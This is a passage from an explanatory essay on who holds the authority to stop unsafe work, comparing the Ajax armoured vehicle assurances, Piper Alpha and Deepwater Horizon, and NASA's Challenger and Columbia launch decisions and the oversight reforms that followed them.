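The request also came so late that the five could do little more than pass on what their staff already believed, because nobody can inspect a fleet of armoured vehicles in a day. The Army had declared the vehicle ready seven weeks earlier, and three of the five were senior Army commanders. Saying no would have meant contradicting their own service on the eve of a ministerial announcement. The other two ran the programme and the procurement organisation, so all five had a stake in Ajax entering service.

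### Exercise Titan Storm

Just over a week after the announcement, the Army took 61 Ajax vehicles to Salisbury Plain for Exercise Titan Storm. It stopped the exercise on 22 November, after eight days, because soldiers had symptoms like those of noise and vibration injury. Felstead reports 33 affected soldiers. Markson (2026), in *‘Angry is an understatement’*, reports 35 but adds that two turned out to have symptoms unrelated to Ajax, which probably explains the difference.

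Pollard paused all training on the vehicle on 26 November, UK Defence Journal reported. In December another soldier suffered vibration-related injuries, and Pollard also halted trials and testing. None of the soldiers on the exercise needed hospital treatment, and all had returned to normal duties by the end of April 2026.

Westminster Brief's *Ajax Armoured Vehicle* (2025), a transcript of Commons exchanges on 8 December, quotes James Cartlidge, a former Conservative procurement minister, telling Pollard, his Labour successor, "We have both been misled". Both had asked about the vehicle's noise and vibration problems, and Cartlidge said that officials had assured him, too, that these were solved.

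Pollard told MPs that Ajax had covered 42,000 kilometres in testing without injuries of this kind. That figure could have sincerely convinced people that the vehicle was safe, just as people had trusted the Nimrod because of its 30 years in the air. But vehicles may get more careful maintenance on a test programme than on a winter exercise. Three other exercises took place between July and Titan Storm, and Obese-Jecty asked how many soldiers had been hurt on them. A week after the answer was due, the ministry had still not replied. If there were injuries on those exercises, the assurances of 4 November would look considerably worse.

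### What "safe to operate" left out

Pollard commissioned a ministerial review of the advice that ministers, senior officials and military leaders had received, and reported its findings to the Commons on 22 January 2026. According to Markson, the review found that the department's submissions had accurately called Ajax safe to operate but "did not reflect the full breadth of known aggregated safety risk" (the combined danger from all the known problems), particularly the vibration injuries and the programme's history. A minister who is told that a vehicle is safe, but not that it has injured people, has no particular reason to ask for more information.

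The technical findings show how such an assurance could be defensible and still mislead. On 28 April, Pollard (2026) told Parliament that the Army's safety investigators had found noise and vibration below the legal exposure limits. They found no single cause of the symptoms and thought several had probably combined. Some vehicles had incorrectly tensioned tracks or loose or missing bolts on the engine deck. Crews varied in training and experience, the weather was cold, and the air inside the vehicles was poor. An official who checked only noise and vibration against the legal limits could have passed the vehicle and missed what was making people ill.

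A panel of 51 experts later agreed that Ajax was safe "when operated and maintained within the correct parameters", according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026). That conclusion is little evidence that a vehicle with missing bolts is safe. Pollard needed to know whether the particular vehicles soldiers were about to use met those parameters.

Felstead quotes the finding of Simcock's review that the vehicles' quality in November 2025 was "well short" of what operations would have required, and that design and build faults made them hard to operate and maintain. An assurance that vehicles are safe if well maintained is weaker than it sounds when they are hard to maintain.

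The submission that reached Pollard called Ajax "demonstrably safe to operate", a stronger claim than "safe to operate". In the rules for military flying, the word "demonstrably" encourages caution, but the minister received it as part of a conclusion. A demonstration would have included the maintenance records, the injury reports and the faults that crews had found.

### Warnings that did not reach the minister

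Some of that information was available at lower levels. Pollard said in January that people had been raising issues with the programme but nobody had passed them up to an appropriate level. Simcock also found that soldiers were not listened to, according to Lynch's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (2026). Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, the Commander Land Forces, accepted the criticism, saying "We did not listen well enough" (Fox and Lion, *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review*, 2026).

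Soldiers preparing newly delivered vehicles took some of their complaints to Fill Your Boots, a social media account run by Alfie Usher. Obese-Jecty described Usher as the programme's "chief whistleblower". Pollard had reminded MPs in December that every organisation involved had a confidential procedure for reporting concerns. If soldiers preferred a social media account, they probably expected little from those procedures.

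Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, although John Healey, the Defence Secretary, had earlier told the Commons Defence Committee that "vital information was withheld", as UK Defence Journal reported. According to Fox and Lion, the review blamed optimism bias, poor communication and failures of listening and assurance.

If Simcock is right, a penalty for lying would not have applied to any of the five, because each could have believed what they told the minister. Holding them responsible for what they ought to have found out would have had more effect, but only if they also had the time and staff to find it out.

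### Who could have refused

It remains unclear who formally held the duty holder roles for Ajax in November 2025, or who signed its safety case. Pollard did not answer either question in the statements of April and July 2026. In *Ajax Vehicles*, another written answer, Pollard (2025) had declined in December 2025 to give further details of the assurances while the ministerial review was running.

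The Army had duty holders for other vehicles. When Pollard discussed Titan Storm in the Commons, he also described a fault in the Army's fleet of support trucks. Duty holders could allow limited use of the trucks, within strict parameters, during repairs, which Pollard offered as an example of the system working properly. It would therefore be surprising if nobody had held a similar position for Ajax, but neither Pollard's lists nor Simcock's five include anyone identified by that role.

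There is also no public record that any of the five refused to give the reassurance, or that anyone overruled a formal objection. People lower down had raised problems, but, like the safety adviser on the ferry, they could not stop a declaration by doing so.

Pollard was the person who could most clearly have stopped the announcement. As a minister outside the Army's chain of command, he could have withheld it until the evidence was better, and he seems to have had enough doubt to ask for personal assurances. But he had no independent source of information about the vehicles. If all five people he asked relied on reports from the same programme, the later answers added little to the first. One engineer with no stake in the programme, inspecting a sample of vehicles, might have been more useful.

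Cartlidge drew a similar lesson and urged Pollard to bring in an engineering organisation from outside the ministry, with "no skin in the game", to judge whether Ajax was viable. Pollard was already assembling outside experts, but the soldiers had fallen ill by then.

The power to stop Ajax worked once people had symptoms that nobody could overlook. The ministry halted the trials in 2021, the Army stopped Titan Storm, and Pollard then suspended training. But a refusal on 4 November would have had to be based on loose bolts, old injury reports and a suspicion that the summary was too optimistic.

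### A new leadership and the same failings

On 22 January 2026 Pollard withdrew Ajax's initial operating capability and announced that Chris Bowbrick, the senior responsible owner, was no longer in that role. Pollard would not discuss individual personnel matters. Bowbrick was the only one of the five office-holders on Simcock's list whose departure Pollard announced that day. Pollard also passed oversight of the programme to the National Armaments Director, whose office had supplied one of the assurances, though by his own account an acting director had written it.

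Removing Bowbrick made someone visibly answerable, and it is reasonable to ask a programme's owner why ministers did not hear about its injuries. But the other four had also given reassurance, and three of them commanded the soldiers who were hurt. If only one person is held responsible for a judgement that several people shared, the others may decide that it is safest not to be the programme's named owner.

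Simcock's strongest evidence against blaming individuals is that "many of the shortcomings I have found were also evident" to Sheldon, although the programme's leadership had changed completely in between. Simcock concluded that the causes were cultural and systemic. The ministry had also tried to fix the role of senior responsible owner. In December Pollard told MPs that it had implemented Sheldon's recommendations on the role and that leadership had greatly improved as a result, but six weeks later the programme's owner was no longer in post.

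The repetition is good evidence that replacing people was not enough, but weaker evidence that personal accountability can't work, because the new leaders inherited many of the old pressures. The National Audit Office had warned in 2022 that the contract encouraged General Dynamics to keep making vehicles while technical problems were unresolved. The senior responsible owner still had a late programme to deliver, and a new person in that job, with the same target and the same filtered reports, might well make the same mistake.

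Another explanation is that the programme lacked a single, independent person whose refusal would have stopped it. The record supports this only in part. Several senior people gave assurances, and none of them was clearly independent of the programme. But the duty holders' names and powers are not public, so someone may have had the right to refuse. That right would not have been enough by itself. Pollard could have refused, but he went ahead because the people he asked told him the vehicle was safe. A duty holder who received the same summary might have signed too.

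Simcock's explanation and this one can both be true. A culture in which people are slow to report bad news explains why the five did not know more, and the lack of an independent signer would explain why nobody had to check the vehicles before the Army declared Ajax ready. An independent signer with weeks to inspect vehicles and question crews would have had a fair chance of finding the missing bolts.

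The ministry seems to have seen a weakness in how it had divided responsibility. In April Pollard announced that, "taking lessons from the aviation industry", the Army would appoint named individuals to be separately responsible for operating and maintaining the vehicle. The aim was to prevent a commander's desire to use Ajax from compromising its safety. For instance, if the maintainer reports that the tracks are slack, the person who needs the vehicles for an exercise should not be the one who decides that the tracks are good enough.

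As Pollard described it, the arrangement is weaker than the one for military aircraft. Both named individuals will be within the Army's chain of command, whereas aviation duty holders answer for safety outside it and need an independent regulator's endorsement. Pollard did not say whether the maintainer could keep a vehicle off an exercise over a commander's objection, or who could overrule the maintainer. He did not mention the new roles in his July statement announcing that trials had restarted.

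By the time the Simcock Review appeared, limited training had resumed and the programme's cost had risen above £8 billion. General Dynamics now reports to Pollard's office every 30 days on its quality improvements. These reports give the minister a regular source of information beyond the five office-holders, but they come from the company that builds the vehicles.

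## Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon: authority to stop work that went unused

It is still unclear who, if anyone, could formally have refused to declare Ajax ready. Two offshore oil disasters are easier to judge because in both, people had the authority to stop work but did not use it in time.

Britain has put a named person in charge of each offshore installation since the 1970s. After the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in 1965, killing 13 people, an inquiry recommended that every rig have an unquestioned "master", as a ship does. A 1971 Act created the post of offshore installation manager, who is responsible for the safety of everyone on board.

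Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, run by Occidental Petroleum. Oil from Piper and two neighbouring platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, flowed into one line to Orkney, and gas from Tartan passed through Piper on its way to shore.

### The permit for the missing valve

On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from a standby pump on Piper Alpha and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The main pump failed at about 21:45. The night shift apparently started the standby pump without knowing that the valve was missing, and the escaping fuel exploded at about 22:00. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Macleod and Richardson (2018) report in *Piper Alpha* that a leak of as little as 30 kilograms could have caused the first explosion.

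Piper had a system of signed permits that should have prevented this. Workers needed a permit to take equipment out of service and had to bring it in person to the operator who approved it. SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study that follows the official inquiry closely, explains that workers often skipped the meeting. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office rather than the control room, and filed them by trade rather than by location. An operator could therefore know about the permit for the pump's maintenance and miss the one for its valve.

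Steve Rae, an electrician who survived, recalled in the National Academies' workshop record *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) that he sometimes went to the control room for a signature, found nobody there, and got a coffee while he waited. The inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people didn't follow it and hadn't been trained in it, and that nobody monitored it.

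The explosion wrecked the control room and disabled the public address system. Piper's installation manager gave no order to evacuate, and according to Rae at least 84 people waited in the living quarters for instructions. Smoke had blocked the way to the lifeboats, and the survivors escaped by climbing down ropes or jumping into the sea. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, concluded that significantly fewer people might have died in the living quarters if someone had told them to get out any way they could. The manager had all the authority the 1971 Act could give, but Occidental had not adequately trained Piper's managers or workers for a major emergency.

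### Claymore keeps producing

Claymore's installation manager, S.B. Sandlin, learned of the fire almost at once. The operations superintendent, Davidson, repeatedly raised shutting down with Sandlin. SINTEF's timeline, taken from Cullen's report, shows what they knew as the night went on.

| Time | News reaching Claymore | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 22:00 | A mayday call reports fire and an explosion on Piper | Sandlin treats it as a serious emergency but expects Piper to control it |
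| About 22:15 | A support vessel near Piper reports fire and heavy smoke | Davidson wants to shut the oil line; Sandlin sees steady pipeline pressure and continues |
| 22:20 | The telephone system fails | Davidson raises a shutdown again |
| 22:30 | The fire is spreading and people are in the water | Davidson asks again; Sandlin still trusts Piper's fire pumps |
| About 22:50 | Flames engulf Piper after another huge explosion | Davidson shouts to Sandlin, who is speaking to managers on shore, to ask them about shutting down |
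| About 23:00 | | Claymore begins a controlled shutdown, which takes ten minutes |

Occidental's emergency manual let Sandlin, as an installation manager, shut down production without anyone's permission. But under the same manual, staff on the platform in trouble were expected to start a shutdown of the whole system and tell neighbouring platforms to follow. Sandlin testified that he would have stopped if Piper's crew had asked. They could not ask once they had lost their control room and radio. Piper's manager had not asked Claymore to stop during a serious incident on Piper in 1984, and this precedent also influenced Sandlin.

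Steady pressure in the pipeline was poor evidence that Piper was safe, but it gave Sandlin a reason to wait. Stopping production had an immediate and visible cost, while the harm from continuing was uncertain and happening on another platform. Even when Claymore shut down, its staff used a slower method instead of an immediate emergency shutdown, to avoid trouble with the compressors.

Witnesses disagreed about who finally decided to shut down Claymore. Sandlin said he decided after hearing how much worse the fire was, and deliberately consulted nobody because the decision was his. J.L. MacAllan, Occidental's production and pipeline manager on shore, said he ordered the shutdown after learning that Claymore was still producing. Cullen concluded that Sandlin had not wanted to take responsibility for stopping and that the shutdown resulted directly from MacAllan's instructions.

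Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* attributes the delay in shutting down both neighbouring platforms to crews who did not feel empowered to stop production without instructions from shore. That fits Davidson's behaviour. Sandlin testified that his subordinates could have shut Claymore down themselves, but Davidson kept asking him instead. Even if the manual allows it, an employee who stops a platform against the manager's stated decision has to be very sure of being right.

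The timing of Tartan's shutdown is less clear. According to a timeline in *Piper Alpha* (Rae, 2016), Tartan's manager ordered an end to gas exports to Piper at about 22:15. Macleod and Richardson put the start of Tartan's oil shutdown at about 22:40. Both times could be right, since oil and gas travelled in separate lines.

The oil probably mattered more than the gas. Macleod and Richardson explain that nobody could have emptied the high-pressure gas lines fast enough to make a real difference. But a valve on Piper's oil line seems not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other platforms could flow back into the fire. The burning oil heated the gas line from Tartan until it ruptured at about 22:20, after which Piper could not be saved.

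Cullen thought the rupture would probably have happened later if the other platforms had stopped producing oil before 22:20, but he was less sure that stopping later would have helped. Davidson first asked for a shutdown at about 22:15. Most of Sandlin's delay therefore came after 22:20, although an immediate stop might have given the men on Piper more time to escape.

### Why Cullen put the main duty on the company

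Cullen's report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations. The central one was that the company operating an installation should submit a safety case to the regulator for acceptance. John Wakeham, the Energy Secretary, told MPs that the operator would keep "the primary responsibility for safety" (Hansard, 1990). The operator would also have to audit its own safety management, and the regulator would review those audits.

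Cullen reasoned that responsibility belongs mainly to those who create a risk and those who work with it. A company that designs its own safety system is also more likely to understand it and make it work than one that follows someone else's rules. Detailed regulations can cover only the dangers their drafters thought of, and people can become complacent if they believe obeying the rules is enough.

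The causes of the disaster also pointed to the company. In The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, Cullen recalled that management had rejected subsea isolation valves and fireproofing for parts of the structure as impractical. No installation manager could have fixed that on the night of the disaster. SINTEF adds that Occidental's management took a lack of reported problems as a sign that the permit system was working. An accident that killed a worker on Piper in September 1987 had exposed faults in the permits and shift handovers, but the company did not fix them.

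Government inspectors could not have carried the main duty either. They visited Piper in June 1987 and June 1988 and missed obvious faults. Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, told MPs that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that recruitment had been difficult and that the government was raising pay. Cullen's remedy was to move offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive and make auditing companies' safety management the inspectors' main job.

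A manager cannot tell from a duty on the company when to stop production, so Cullen dealt with Claymore's problem separately. He recommended that operators should have to write, and regularly review, a procedure for shutting down when continued production could worsen an emergency on a connected installation. A manager following such a procedure no longer has to defend stopping as a personal choice. Cullen also believed that regular exercises would have prevented many of the misunderstandings and much of the indecision on Claymore and Tartan.

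Regulations made in 1995 defined the installation manager's position more closely. The company that operates or owns the installation must appoint a competent manager, provide appropriate resources, and make sure that everyone on board can find out who the manager is. The manager runs the installation on the company's behalf, whereas a military aviation duty holder accepts risk personally.

Personal blame for Piper Alpha fell on workers rather than company directors. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Labour and trade unions called for Occidental's prosecution, but prosecutors never brought criminal charges. In a 1997 civil case, a judge found two workers negligent, one for failing to tighten the plate over the opening and the other for putting the pump back into use without checking its condition. Both had died in the disaster, the second after setting out through the smoke to start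 the fire pumps.

### A failed test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The job had passed its deadline of 8 March and was far over budget. The crew planned to seal the well and leave it for another rig. Before leaving, they had to remove the heavy drilling mud whose weight was holding back the oil and gas. The cement at the bottom of the well would then have to hold back the oil and gas.

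A negative-pressure test checks whether the cement can do this:

1. The crew replaces some of the heavy mud with lighter seawater and closes a seal so that the mud above it no longer presses down on the well.
2. They open a valve, let the remaining pressure fall to zero and close the valve again.
3. They wait. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. If the pressure rises, oil or gas is probably getting in.

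On the Deepwater Horizon, drill pipe pressure kept coming back and eventually reached about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew then watched a narrower pipe connected to the same well, which showed no pressure or flow for half an hour. The two pressures should have matched, so the difference needed an explanation before anyone removed more mud.

They accepted the explanation of a "bladder effect", in which mud above the seal supposedly pressed on it and raised the pressure below. The well site leaders said this explanation came from Jason Anderson, a senior Transocean drilling supervisor who died in the explosion and could not give his own account. But mud pressing on the seal should have affected both pipes, and one still read zero. The leaders treated the zero reading as a pass anyway. The well blew out about two hours later, killing 11 people and spilling oil for 87 days.

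The presidential commission's chief counsel found that BP's well site leaders had accepted "facially implausible explanations" for the results, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. An interim report by the National Academies traced the accident to the decision to proceed despite several tests indicating the cement had failed. Federal rules did not require the test or explain how to interpret it.

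### Who could have stopped

BP's well site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, could have halted the job by rejecting the test, as could Transocean's senior staff. Everyone else on board had stop-work authority, a right offshore companies give workers to halt any job they believe is unsafe. Nobody used it to stop the crew from removing the mud.

The official findings suggest that a lack of formal authority was not the main problem. People can only stop work over a danger they recognise, and those who understood the test best had just agreed on a harmless explanation for its odd result. A deckhand who trusted them had no reason to object. A knowledgeable BP engineer was visiting the rig, but nobody asked the engineer about the result. Claims Journal (2011) quotes the commission's view that if anyone had consulted this engineer or one on shore, "the blowout might never have happened".

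Workers who do see a danger may still find it hard to refuse. At the National Academies workshop, Lillian Espinoza-Gala, a former offshore supervisor who later studied the disaster, described an earlier dispute. In March, managers told Anderson and a colleague to drill faster. Anderson warned BP's well site leader and a senior engineer that the well was fragile, and the argument became heated, but the two men obeyed. The next day oil or gas pushed into the well. Anderson asked for a transfer to another rig and was due to leave on the morning after the explosion.

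If this account is right, Anderson saw the danger, reported it to the people in charge and still carried on. To stop work, he would have had to defy a direct instruction on a late and expensive well while depending on the same managers for his next job. Asking for a transfer was safer for him, but it left the rest of the crew on a rig he thought was dangerous.

Managers were also unsure of their own powers. After BP reorganised its engineers, the well team leader complained to a supervisor about "paranoia" and chaos and asked, "What is my authority?" Espinoza-Gala dates the complaint to 17 April, three days before the blowout, when last-minute changes to the plan had brought the well site leaders to their "wits' end".

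The same uncertainty affected the emergency disconnect, which was supposed to seal the well and release the rig. Transocean's installation manager, Jimmy Harrell, commanded the rig while it was attached to a well. Its captain, Curt Kuchta, took command when it was moving or in an emergency. A blowout on an attached rig met both conditions, and Coast Guard investigators concluded that the arrangement had caused confusion at a critical moment. The subsea supervisor, Christopher Pleasant, went to the bridge and pressed the disconnect button without waiting for Kuchta's order. The rig stayed attached, probably because the explosions had already damaged the connections to the equipment on the seabed, so an order before the explosions might have worked.

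In 2013 US regulators required offshore operators to give everyone on a facility the authority to stop work, and to identify one person with ultimate authority over work there. The second requirement addresses the confusion over whether Harrell or Kuchta was in charge. Neither requirement would necessarily have helped with the pressure test, because Kaluza and Vidrine already knew the decision was theirs.

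### The case against the well site leaders

In 2012 prosecutors charged Kaluza and Vidrine with 22 counts of manslaughter, two for each death, and one offence under the Clean Water Act. Kaluza had been on the rig for only four days, filling in for a well site leader who was on a training course. BP pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the deaths, but nobody at the company more senior than the two men faced a manslaughter charge.

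In March 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of half the manslaughter counts against the two men. Those counts relied on an old law about deaths caused by ships' officers and crew, and the court held that it covered people responsible for running a vessel, not those supervising a well. Prosecutors dropped the rest that December. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the pollution offence, paid $50,000 and received no prison sentence. He testified against Kaluza, but a jury acquitted Kaluza in February 2016. Vidrine died in June 2017.

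Espinoza-Gala called the people charged with manslaughter the disaster's second group of victims. That is generous to two men who accepted a failed safety test, but they had not chosen the well's budget or timetable. They faced the charges for three years over a judgement that several people on the rig had shared. BP bore a far larger financial cost, about $70 billion by 2018.

The prosecutions are weak evidence that a threat of punishment would have made the well site leaders more careful. Kaluza and Vidrine were on the rig and could have died if they misread the test, which is a stronger reason for care than any prison sentence. They needed someone who could tell them that the bladder effect made no sense, and a rule against continuing without that person's agreement.

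## NASA: refusals to sign before Challenger and after Columbia

In 1986, NASA's rules barred it from launching a space shuttle until each contractor had certified in writing that its part was ready. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Before midnight, a Thiokol vice president signed a recommendation to go ahead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

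### Thiokol's advice against launching

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber O-rings. Hot gas that got past both rings could destroy the shuttle. A joint opened slightly as the booster ignited, so the first ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, trusted the second ring as a backup for only about the first 170 milliseconds. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

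The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening before the launch from sworn testimony. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. On the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and engineers later found jet-black grease between them, a sign that gas had passed the first ring. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

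Officials at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, objected to Thiokol's recommendation. They had some grounds, since gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, argued that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection.

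Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who ran the booster programme, then told NASA that he could not recommend a launch. If he had stopped there, *Challenger* would probably not have launched. Instead he asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, and they were off the call for half an hour.

Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, began by calling for a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but each gave up when he realised he was not persuading them. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then joined Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager in supporting the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room had spoken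 in favour of it.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read the new recommendation to NASA. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already made his case and respected management's right to decide. The Marshall officials had not heard the private discussion and could easily have taken the silence for agreement.

### Having to prove that the launch was unsafe

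Before earlier launches, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. Lund told the Rogers Commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he had not noticed the reversal until several days after the meeting.

The reversal mattered because Thiokol had almost no data on cold launches. Having no flights below 53°F is a reason to wait when the contractor must show that a launch is safe. Once the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, the same gap in the data left them without the evidence they needed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the proof he had been looking for did not exist. Five of the six booster joints held on *Challenger*, so a "proof" that cold joints fail would have been wrong about most of them.

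Participants disagreed about how hard Marshall had pushed. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, having grown used to O-ring damage over several years. The commission was harsher, finding that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

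Lund was in a weak position under both explanations. He was both the head of engineering and a manager, so Mason could ask him to stop thinking as an engineer without removing him from the decision. A written rule about who has to prove what might have helped him. The British regulation on military flying, for example, requires that a risk be "demonstrably" acceptable.

### McDonald's refusal and Kilminster's signature

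Allan McDonald directed Thiokol's booster motor project and was the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. He told the Rogers Commission that when he heard the forecast that afternoon, he asked colleagues in Utah to make sure this was "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". While the Utah group was off the line, he argued with Mulloy and Reinartz that the motor was not qualified for such cold. He said that if something went wrong, he would not want to be the person explaining the launch to a board of inquiry.

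NASA wanted Thiokol's new recommendation in writing. McDonald said for the rest of his life that he had refused to sign it. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it to Florida at about 11:45 p.m.

Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents. The two accounts do not differ much. McDonald and Kilminster took turns attending launches and speaking for Thiokol there, so McDonald could reasonably have expected to sign. It is less clear how firmly McDonald had opposed the launch on the teleconference. Just before the break, he had asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's argument that the second ring would seal, and both Mulloy and Hardy took that as support for launching.

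McDonald refused to sign, but NASA needed a signature from Thiokol, and his boss was willing to provide one. The process did not require anyone to record that a senior engineer had declined or to ask him why.

After the teleconference, McDonald argued for a delay again. He added two reasons: ice on the launch pad, and seas so rough that the ships sent to recover the boosters were heading for shore. The NASA officials told him that the decision was not his concern but that they would pass on his points as advice. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, and discussed the ships and the ice but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that NASA would not have launched if he had known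 of a 53-degree limit.

William Lucas, the director of Marshall, knew that some people at Thiokol had advised against launching. He did not tell Aldrich, because at about 5 a.m. he had seen the document with Kilminster's signature and it had satisfied him. If Lucas had seen McDonald's objection beside it, he might have asked what the argument was about.

Earlier sign-offs had also hidden the O-ring problem. In 1985, after finding damage to an O-ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*, and neither Aldrich nor his superior knew it existed. Kilminster and Mulloy both signed certificates in the readiness papers for *Challenger*, which were several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

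After McDonald testified, Thiokol took away much of his responsibility. It restored his position under pressure from Congress, and he led the redesign of the joint.

### Columbia and the dependent safety staff

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers tried to get satellite pictures of the damage, but managers did not support the requests. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing as the shuttle returned through the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

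The engineers were in much the same position as Boisjoly. Managers would not ask for pictures without evidence that the foam had endangered the shuttle, but the pictures were the best way to get that evidence. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer working on the problem, wrote an email strongly protesting the decision not to request them, but never sent it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, because the Rogers Commission had criticised NASA's "silent safety" system 17 years earlier, but it found only the "vestiges of a once robust systems safety program". The shuttle programme paid for much of the work of the safety staff who were supposed to check it, and some people held posts in both the programme and the safety organisation. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but did little to challenge the managers. They also lacked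 the means to do their own detailed analyses, so they relied on the programme's.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. This body should have "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", according to the summary carried by Spaceflight Now. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint himself. The shuttle programme also could not have kept accepting foam loss, which had broken the programme's design rules on most of the flights for which NASA had pictures. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said in a FlightGlobal article by Warwick. The board predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes.

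### Technical authority, consent and formal dissent

NASA (2004) reported in its plan for returning to flight that it had created an Engineering and Safety Center to carry out independent tests and analysis. In 2005 it gave named engineers "warrants", each granting authority over the technical requirements in one area. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that April, soon replaced the warrants with a broader system that operates through the engineering and safety chiefs at NASA's field centres.

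That system gives each programme two lines of authority. Programme managers control the budget and schedule. Technical authorities for engineering, safety and health report through a separate line up to the administrator, and their funding comes from outside the programme, so a manager who dislikes an engineer's objection can't respond by cutting the engineer's budget.

Where a risk to human life remains after precautions, NASA requires three separate agreements:

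- the technical authority agrees, on technical grounds, that the risk is acceptable;
- the people who will be exposed to the risk, or their official representatives and supervisors, formally consent to it;
- the programme manager formally accepts it.

The second agreement goes further than the British system for military aircraft, in which a commander accepts the risk on behalf of the crews. Its value depends on what the astronauts know. *Challenger*'s crew did not know about the argument over the O-rings, so they would presumably have consented if NASA had asked them that morning.

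NASA also has a procedure for formal dissent. Suppose an engineer thinks a valve needs another month of testing and the programme manager wants to fly without the extra testing. The engineer can disagree but support the decision, and many disputes end there. Otherwise, the engineer can register a formal dissent. The two then write down the facts they agree on, their opposing positions and their reasons, and present them to the next level in both their chains of command. If those officials can't settle the dispute, it moves up again, as far as the administrator if necessary.

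On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, a dissent of this kind would have reached Aldrich along with Boisjoly's reasons. But Boisjoly would have had to bypass his own managers, which he believed he had no business doing, and he worked for a contractor rather than NASA.

### Two "no-go" positions on STS-121

On the first shuttle flight after *Columbia*, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off the fuel tank but missed the shuttle. NASA removed the section of foam that the piece came from but left the ice-frost ramps in place. These were blocks of foam that stopped ice from forming on the brackets along the outside of the tank. Engineers rated the loss of foam from the ramps as "probable" over the life of the programme and its possible consequences as "catastrophic".

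The next mission was STS-121, flown by the shuttle *Discovery*. At the flight readiness review in June 2006, Christopher Scolese, NASA's chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, its chief safety officer, both took a "no-go" position because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. They signed the flight readiness certificate but recorded their objections on it. Griffin heard their arguments, accepted the risk and approved the launch.

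Shuttle managers left the ramps alone because removing the other foam was already a major change to the tank's aerodynamics, and they preferred to test one such change at a time. A hurried redesign might also have shed foam. Griffin also considered the schedule. NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010 and needed many more flights to finish the International Space Station. He argued that losing months in 2006 would force NASA to rush later flights, which could be more dangerous than launching now.

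The space station made the disagreement much less severe. *Columbia* had not been able to reach it, but *Discovery* was already going there. Its crew could inspect the heat shield with cameras on a long boom, and if they found damage they could not repair, they could shelter on the station until another shuttle came. Foam damage becomes deadly during re-entry, so NASA had time to find it. Scolese and O'Connor agreed that this protected the crew, so they did not contest Griffin's decision further. They still objected, mainly to the risk of losing the shuttle itself. Griffin openly accepted that risk and said he would move to end the shuttle programme if it lost another vehicle.

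*Discovery* launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. That tells us very little about who was right, because a safe flight was very likely whether the chance of disastrous foam damage was one in 100 or one in 10,000. The shuttle's O-rings had also survived 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster.

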